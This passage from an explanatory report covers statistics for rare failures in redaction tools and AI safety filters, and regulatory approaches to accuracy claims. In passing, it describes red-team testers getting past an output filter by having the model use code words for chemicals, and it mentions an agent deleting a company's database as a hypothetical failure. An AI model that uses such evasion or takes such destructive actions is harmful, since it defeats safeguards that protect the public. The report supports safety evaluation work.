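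A second layer in de-identification can also conceal missed identifiers instead of catching them. If a tool replaces every name it finds with a realistic invented one, a reader may not be able to tell that a name it missed is real. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight", and Morpheus is among the tools that use it. In a small pilot, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) asked three readers to look for real identifiers in 81 clinical notes treated this way (*Hiding in plain sight*). The results suggested that readers would overlook about 90% of the missed identifiers. At that rate, a tool that misses 5% of identifiers would expose only 0.5%, the same as a tool with 99.5% recall that replaces identifiers with blanks.

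Later tests by Carrell and other researchers were less encouraging:

| Test | Residuals that the attackers found | Share of their guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Four human readers, 200 notes (2020) | 27% | 37% |
| Attack assisted by machine learning, 800 notes (2019) | 68% | 52% |

In the 2019 test, the attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 real identifiers and wrongly picked out 191 invented ones. For a tool with 95% recall, these results would mean human readers find about 1.3% of all identifiers and the assisted attacker finds 3.4%. Both are below the 5% that would be visible if the tool left blanks, and the attackers could not be sure which guesses were right. But the protection is much weaker than the pilot suggested or Scaiano and colleagues assumed in their risk estimates.

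The protection also depends on the quality of the invented details. Rorris and colleagues acknowledge that the version of Morpheus they tested drew its replacements from small pools, and that some replacements followed English rather than Greek formats. A reader who noticed this could more easily pick out the real details.

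## Measuring rare and severe failures

The most serious failures are often too rare to appear in a test. A filter that passes 300 test cases in a row may still fail sometimes, because that result only puts an upper bound on its likely failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a filter fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

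(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the number of clean tests that a developer needs for a given claim:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
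| Below 1 in a million | 3 million |

If one test fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if two fail, it becomes 6.3. A developer who wants to show a failure rate below one in a million and sees one failure would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

None of the 500 Greek notes processed by Morpheus still contained the patient's own full name, so the upper bound on the rate of this failure is 0.6%. The true rate could be lower, or even zero, but a hospital that released 100,000 similar notes could not rule out 600 that still contained the patient's full name.

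*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that answered one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully would still get a clean result 59% of the time, and one that did so once in 10,000 would get it 95% of the time. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

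Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, because they give good evidence about common failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

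### Correlated and unrepresentative tests

Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this roughly by replacing n with a smaller effective number of tests:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten versions each, a correlation of only 0.1 makes them equivalent to 158 independent tests and raises the upper bound from 1% to 1.9%. If the versions of each template always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%. Similarly, in de-identification, a hospital that checks the letterhead on 300 of its own notes has done little more than one independent test, because the notes share the same letterhead.

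Attacks by skilled testers are even less independent, because the testers use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. Kaur recommends counting a whole campaign of such attacks as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

Developers don't always publish enough information to make these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that ever produced a bad response, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%, but not how often a user would receive one.

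A reported zero can be equally hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results published by several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count is the number of independent tests. A "0%" with no denominator could mean 0 of 20 or, after rounding, 4 of 1,000. The paper's audit covered only one document per developer, so it does not show how common these problems are.

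No number of tests is enough if they do not resemble real use. A filter could pass three million tests in English and fail every time in another language. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is only a mild criticism of the benchmarks, because they are supposed to resemble attacks and most of the real queries were ordinary. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether the benchmarks resemble them.

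### Comparing 13 failures with two

Small counts are imprecise even when they come from many tests. For example, Anthropic's tests of its weapons filters found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the rebuilt 2025 design and two in the single combined filter. The intervals below assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
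|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the first two systems have the same upper limit, so these counts alone do not establish that the newer filter is better. Intervals can overlap even when the systems really differ, so comparing the two directly helps. If both systems were equally vulnerable and testers found 15 vulnerabilities in total, there would be about a 25% chance that two or fewer were in the newer filter, because it received fewer queries.

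The case for the newer designs is stronger when they are taken together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the last three systems, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. But Anthropic changed some of the test questions and the payments during the testing, and the queries were not independent attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger than these figures reflect. The query count also depends on a choice by Cunningham and colleagues to include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

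Testers also took longer to find a method that got all eight questions answered, which is encouraging, but the time for the single combined filter comes from only one observation. They found nearly the same number of such methods per query against both designs.

The reason for the redesign may be the best evidence that the new filter is an improvement. The older output filter checked the model's answer without the question, so testers could get past it by having the model use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that also checks the question is more likely to detect the code. This evidence does not depend on whether testers found two vulnerabilities or three.

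### What safety engineers learned

Aircraft and industrial machinery engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

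Engineers could instead fix each fault they find, measure how quickly the software improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

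In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To be 50% confident that it will last another billion hours, an engineer would first have to test it for a billion hours without a failure.

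Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, such as a company's record with similar products, could make up for limited testing. If a company has used the same method for ten systems and all ten met their targets, similar reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. That evidence is useful but far too weak to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours. They concluded that someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to be confident of a million hours must have been confident before the test.

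Carmakers have the same problem with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that demonstrating that the cars are safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. In the simplest case, described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

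AI developers can test much faster than carmakers because software can write prompts and grade the answers. Running three million prompts would be expensive but possible. It would be much harder to think of three million attacks that are genuinely different from each other and also typical of what attackers will try.

Many industries set reliability targets by how dangerous a failure would be. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each level has one target range of failure rates for systems that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that work continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require to show that a system is within the upper limit of its range.

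| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

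A safety filter with a 5% miss rate would be in the lowest band. The comparison is loose because, unlike a safety filter, a factory's shutdown system doesn't usually face people looking for conditions under which it fails. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

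Kaur suggests running more informative tests instead of simply running more tests. Suppose an expert team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But if the team would break 85% of safe models and still 90% of unsafe ones, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model. Developers therefore need to know how often a team succeeds against models known to be safe and against models known to be unsafe. Kaur invented these percentages and says almost no developer publishes real ones.

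### How severe the failures are

A miss rate counts every failure equally. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood instead. Adding this up over every kind of failure gives the expected harm:

expected harm = sum of (frequency × severity)

Four hypothetical filters each receive 20,000 harmful requests a year and miss 5% of them, or about 1,000. A minor miss, such as an insult, counts as 1 unit of harm, a serious one as 100, and a catastrophic one, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, as a million.

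| Filter | Minor misses per year | Serious misses per year | Catastrophic misses per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 990 | 0 | 10 | 10,000,990 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10,900 |
| D | 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 11,000 |

Filters A and B have the same miss rate, but B's expected harm is about 10,000 times as high because it misses the worst kind of request. This ratio depends on the severity scores, which are hard to justify. Yu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks score harm from 1 to 5 without showing that each step represents a similar increase. On such a scale, a catastrophe would count as only five times as harmful as an insult, and B would look almost as safe as A.

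Expected harm can hide the risk of a catastrophe. Filters C and D have almost the same expected harm, but C causes a steady stream of serious incidents, while D has about a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. In years without a catastrophe, D does less than a tenth as much harm as C, so an operator who compared their records would probably prefer D. Over ten years, D has a nearly 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

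The columns of the table that count misses at each level make this difference visible, and engineers call such a breakdown a severity-frequency table. They can also draw it as an exceedance curve, which shows how often to expect an incident of at least a given severity:

| Harm of at least | Filter C, incidents per year | Filter D, incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
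| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

C's curve falls to zero before it reaches a million, while D's stays at 0.01. The curves don't show which filter is better. An organisation that could recover from either kind of loss might have no preference, but most people would accept a greater amount of ordinary harm to avoid an irreversible catastrophe.

Separating failures by severity also makes the worst ones easier to test for. D has a catastrophic miss on one in two million harmful requests, and confirming that rate with a random sample would take about six million clean tests. But suppose only ten of the 20,000 harmful requests each year could lead to a catastrophe. D then misses one in 1,000 of those, and 3,000 clean tests on requests of that kind would be enough. A few dozen such tests would be more than enough to expose B, which misses all the potentially catastrophic requests.

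### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a query that has always produced a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. Even a test with no failures can therefore be informative, because some queries come closer to causing one than others.

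Their method has three steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries that the model will receive in use.

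The line should be roughly straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the few that the largest values in a big sample tend to follow. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The line then predicts a rate of about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

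Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

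In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. A model can express the same instructions in many ways, so they also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In that test, their predictions of whether any query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

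The forecasts are sensitive to small errors because each relies on only ten points. In the example above, if the riskiest of 1,000 queries had a probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the prediction for 100,000 queries would change from one in 60 to about one in 160. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, so it can't predict what happens when someone invents a new jailbreak. Jones and colleagues say it should extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only up to deployments about a thousand times as large as the test.

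Later methods try to measure the small probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then weight each of its answers by how much less likely the original model is to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, they would see no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The estimate could still be too low if the original model sometimes fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

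In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare failures without an unsafe version of the model. They start many answers with the original model, pause periodically, and use more of their remaining samples to continue the partial answers that seem most likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal activity.

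Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimators can fail on the rarest events, where developers need them most. Some return an estimate of zero, and others are consistently too high or too low. The usual ways of scoring estimators can also be unstable or treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Their method searches the model's internal activity instead of trying different prompts. It produces fewer false zeros, but its estimates depend on an assumption about how that activity is distributed.

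All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Similarly, a naturalist who keeps finding new species in a forest can infer that many more remain. The method gives an upper bound on that chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. The rule of three lacks this protection, so a developer who fixes each failure and stops after the first run of 300 clean tests may have been lucky on that run.

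They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Developers can do fewer careful checks by using a cheaper automatic judge and correcting for its errors. In one version, this cut the careful checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The bound treats all new kinds of failure alike, so the remaining risk of up to 10% could be of harmless mistakes or of an agent deleting a company's database.

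## What laws and regulators now require

Very few laws set a maximum error rate, and none of the rules described here sets a maximum miss rate for redaction tools or safety filters. Some regulators limit the risk to a person. Others require a company to prove the accuracy it advertises, declare its own figures or show an auditor its evidence.

### Risk thresholds

US health law requires an expert who approves de-identified data to find that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS explains that it gives no number because a level of risk that is acceptable for one dataset in one setting may be wrong for a different dataset or setting. The expert decides what counts as very small, based on the likely recipient's ability to identify people in the data.

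HHS doesn't require an expiry date either, but it says some experts certify data only for a limited time because technology and the availability of other information change. When a certificate expires, the hospital should have an expert check whether future releases need more protection. Expiry does not mean that data already released have become unsafe. A short period seems sensible because newer language models are much better at identifying people from the same redacted text.

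The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. Companies must anonymise the reports first, and the agency's guidance recommends that the chance of re-identifying a trial participant be no higher than 0.09, or about one in eleven. A company can instead show that readers can't single out a participant, link records about the same person or infer new facts about them.

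The 0.09 applies to each person, so it is not a 9% miss rate for words or documents. It covers the quasi-identifiers that remain after the company removes names and other direct identifiers. A value of 0.09 corresponds to k-anonymity with k = 11, which means each participant matches at least ten others on those quasi-identifiers. The number is usually traced to a practice among US health agencies of not publishing counts below 11.

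The assumed attacker is a member of the public who will definitely try to identify someone, because anyone can obtain the reports. If the company calculates the risk from only the trial's participants, it also assumes that the attacker knows the target took part. If it uses a larger group of similar patients, it assumes that the attacker doesn't know this, and the calculated risk is lower.

For public releases, the threshold normally applies to the participant at greatest risk. Suppose a company left the names of 90 out of 1,000 participants in its reports and protected the others perfectly. The average risk would be 0.09, but the risk to each of those 90 people would be 1, so the release would fail. A buyer told that a dataset "meets the 0.09 threshold" therefore needs to know whether that figure is an average or a maximum.

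The EMA's threshold of 0.09 is the maximum chance that an attacker who already has someone's details can identify that person in the data. If a trial had 1,100 participants in groups of 11, an attacker who knew everyone's quasi-identifiers and guessed once for each person would name about 100 of them correctly, or 9%. That is far above the 0.013% in the US government's test of Safe Harbor data, but the two figures measure different risks.

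The EMA can be more specific than HHS partly because it deals with one kind of document and one audience. HHS's rule covers everything from a spreadsheet for a single research team to a public collection of notes, so a single risk threshold would be too strict for some releases and too lenient for others. But without a threshold, two experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same data.

### Proof of advertised figures

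The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims, including claims about accuracy. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text.

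Workado settled, and the order became final in August 2025. The company may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The terms the FTC announced did not include a fine, but breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation.

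The order therefore requires Workado to have evidence that matches its claim before it advertises. A good result on academic essays would not support a claim about writing in general. The FTC has long defined "competent and reliable scientific evidence" as tests that qualified people conduct objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts.

This leaves many of the choices that determine a headline figure to the company. The FTC's announcement does not specify a measure, a minimum sample size, a margin of error or a mix of AI and human text. Its own comparison has the same gap, because 53% accuracy could describe very different detectors. In a test where half the texts were AI-written, these two would both score 53%:

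| Detector | AI-written texts caught | Human-written texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely flags anything | 6% | 0% |
| Flags almost everything | 100% | 94% |

A teacher who used the first would miss nearly all the cheating, and one who used the second would accuse nearly every honest student.

The evidence requirement also does little about figures that are true but uninformative. The hypothetical redaction tool that is 95% accurate but misses a quarter of identifying words could meet it, because a proper test would confirm the 95%. The order's wording covers misleading claims separately, so the FTC could still argue that the figure misleads hospitals, but it would have to show how buyers understand "accurate". Buyers also can't examine the evidence, because it stays in the company's files.

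In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data for this purpose. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI made up. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had represented the rate accurately.

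The advertised rate alone doesn't show what Pieces counted as severe, or whether the rate was per summary, per sentence or per fact. If it was per summary, then by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations to support it.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and advertise in line with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the software's known limitations and potentially harmful uses. These terms are more useful to a hospital than the Workado order because the hospital can see the definition and method for itself. Other companies may treat the terms as a warning, but they apply only to Pieces.

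### Declared metrics in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act would make accuracy disclosure routine for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifetime, and the provider must declare in the instructions what that level is and which metrics were used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant to be used on.

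These duties address several of the problems with a single accuracy percentage. A provider whose tool works well on hospital notes but poorly on notes from general practices would have to warn buyers if it knew or could have foreseen this. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Providers must also explain in their technical file why the metrics are suitable.

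The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, however, and it lets the provider choose the metric and the threshold. A provider could declare overall accuracy for a system that looks for something very rare, although an authority might object to that metric as unsuitable. Many of the tools discussed here would also fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include chatbot safety filters or programs that redact hospital notes, though it probably includes detectors that monitor students for cheating during tests.

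The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A major reason for the delay was that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were still drafting the supporting technical standards when the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, so these standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. They may specify how to choose and measure a metric rather than what score to reach, since one score is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a medical scanner.

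### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

The United Kingdom has gone further by writing standards for one type of detector. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA content, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the tool against "minimum standards of accuracy" approved by the government, but the Act does not define accuracy.

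In its December 2024 consultation, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content*, Ofcom rejected the ordinary meaning of accuracy for judging detection tools, because a tool that flags nothing can score well when illegal content is rare. It therefore proposed to look at a range of measures and at how the developer built, tested and maintained the tool.

Ofcom's main proposal was an audit in which an assessor would score the developer's evidence on four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The assessor would review the developer's test results but not run the tool. Ofcom also asked whether to add a second stage, in which it or another body would test similar tools on the same data.

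Even the second stage would not have set a fixed limit on errors. Ofcom gave four reasons against one:

- It would not yet know how a service would use the tool. A detector with many false positives may be acceptable if people check its flags, but not if it deletes content automatically.
- The government might need a separate limit for every combination of technology, type of harm and setting.
- A limit means little without a specified test set, since a tool with 75% precision on one dataset could have a much lower figure on another.
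- The industry had no agreed minimum, so the government might set a limit that no tool could meet, or one low enough for poor tools to pass.

Instead, Ofcom suggested comparing tools with one another. Under one option, a tool would need an F1 score no more than 10% below the best tool's and a similarly competitive result on one other measure, such as speed. This would identify the best tools available, but they might still not be good enough. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, one passing tool has 98% recall and a 20% false positive rate. If one item in 10,000 were illegal, only about one in 2,000 of that tool's flags would be correct.

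### From the 2024 proposal to the final standards

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published on 8 May, contains the draft standards that it recommended to the government. Ofcom dropped independent testing but made the audit stricter:

| | December 2024 proposal | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score for performance metrics | None | 80 out of 100 |
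| Minimum score for each other objective | None | 40 |
| Minimum score for each principle | 50 | 60 |
| Minimum overall score | 60 | 60 |
| False positive rate | Not named in the objective | Developer must evaluate it |
| Independent testing | Possible second stage | Not included |
| Fixed maximum error rate | None | None |

The 80 out of 100 is easy to mistake for 80% accuracy, but it is a score for evidence. Each principle has several objectives, and the assessor asks one or more questions about each objective. An answer gets 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is inadequate or appears misleading. The score is the share of available points, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. If an objective had four questions, for example, the possible results would include these:

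| Points for the four answers | Score | Enough for performance metrics? | Enough for another objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | No | No |

Each principle as a whole must reach 60, so a developer can't pass by scoring 40 on everything else. If every answer earned either 5 points or 1, reaching 60 would require robust evidence on at least half the questions.

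A tool with a high false positive rate could therefore score well if its developer measured and documented the rate thoroughly, while a more accurate tool with poor records could fail. The results themselves matter to some extent, because they must show that the tool can detect the illegal content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the tool suits its intended setting. An assessor could presumably reject a tool with terrible results, but the draft does not state how bad they would have to be.

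The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, on 4 September 2026. The scores in the tables above come from Ofcom's May draft, and the government was free to change them. A developer applying for accreditation should therefore rely on the September document.

### The case for and against an audit

Ofcom gave cost and complexity as reasons for leaving out independent testing. It also acknowledged in its impact assessment a risk that no tool would meet the standards, in which case it could not order a service to use one. Ofcom therefore tried to keep the standards "no higher than is necessary", partly by leaving out independent testing. In 2024 it had warned that testing might deter developers who wanted to keep their technology secret.

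Some participants in an earlier Ofcom workshop feared that the regulator would weaken the standards to accommodate particular technologies instead of deciding which outcomes were acceptable. Ofcom replies that if no tool can pass, probably none is accurate enough.

In the consultation, several respondents asked for firmer tests. The National Crime Agency recommended that test sets have an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content, and suggested that using the same data for every tool could help build trust. Videntifier, which makes technology that matches images against databases of known illegal images, proposed standard test databases. Ofcom decided not to require particular datasets or a fixed ratio, although it agreed that most of the content such tools scan in use is harmless.

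One of Ofcom's arguments for this decision is that it would have no easy way to tell whether developers had run a required test honestly. This is a good reason not to rely on a standard test that developers run themselves, but it applies equally to the results they will now submit for the audit. The difficulty of checking seems a stronger argument for independent testing than against it. In 2024, Ofcom wrote that other organisations' test results are hard to rely on without detailed knowledge of the data.

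Assessors also can't easily compare two tools unless both are tested on the same data. If one developer reports a false positive rate of 0.1% on holiday photographs and another reports 1% on images chosen to resemble illegal ones, the second tool may well be better because its test was harder.

Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and other groups wanted accreditation to include an assessment of the effect on human rights, since a false positive can expose someone's lawful private messages. Ofcom responded that it can't assess that effect until it knows which service would use the tool and for what content, so it will do that when it considers an order.

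In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Smith (2025) makes a related criticism of another Ofcom proposal, under which large platforms would assess and adopt detection technology themselves. Ofcom called the proposal "principles-based", but Smith points out that it describes an evaluation process and sets no concrete parameters for how the technology should operate. Human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be clear and certain. The objection is weaker against accreditation, which does not by itself require any service to scan anything.

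Ofcom's best defence is that accreditation is only an early step. Before Ofcom orders a service to use a tool, it must obtain an expert report on the service, give the provider a chance to object, and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. It expects to consider evidence about the tool's false positive rate at that point, and may have the tool tested independently for that service. Such a test could be more informative than a central one, just as a hospital learns more from testing a redaction tool on its own notes.

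Ofcom has committed only to considering whether that later test is appropriate. A service could therefore have to use a tool whose error rate only its developer had measured. The audit is still an improvement on an advertised percentage, because someone outside the company examines how the developer produced the figure. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to set minimum accuracy standards for these detectors, so there is no record yet of how well such an audit works.

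### Frontier AI laws

A separate group of US state laws covers developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. These laws mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so the safety filters meant to prevent this are directly relevant.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
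| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties includes reporting a failure rate. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its protections are adequate, and must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model. The developer could include the miss rate of its filters or the number of hours testers took to defeat them, but it could also describe the results only in words. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes a figure has a legal reason to make sure it is right.

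Incident reports give regulators a record of serious failures in real use, which test results can't provide. But a count of incidents is not a failure rate, because three incidents could come from a million dangerous requests or from a hundred, and the developer may not know which. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and a developer that monitors its system closely may report more incidents than one that doesn't. Illinois's auditors may be able to examine how a developer measured its filters, but the audit requirement does not by itself make any failure rate public.

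The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Under those standards, auditors could have to check measured failure rates, or only that each company has a safety process and follows it.

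## What an error report should contain

A regulator, auditor or buyer can prevent most of the misreadings described so far by asking for an error report. This is a short document that sets out which failures occur, how often, to whom, how severe they are and how sure the measurement is. These ten questions suit both redaction tools and safety filters:

| Question | Number or document that answers it | Misreading it prevents |
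|---|---|---|
| What did the testers count? | The unit, the rule for a match, and the four counts of true and false positives and negatives | That "95%" means 95% of harmful items caught, or 95% of people protected |
| How close was the test to real use? | Source, date, language and type of the test material, what it leaves out, and results on the buyer's own material | That the score will hold in a new setting |
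| What does the tool miss, and whom does it fail? | Recall for each category, and error rates for each affected group, with counts | That a good average means no weak spots |
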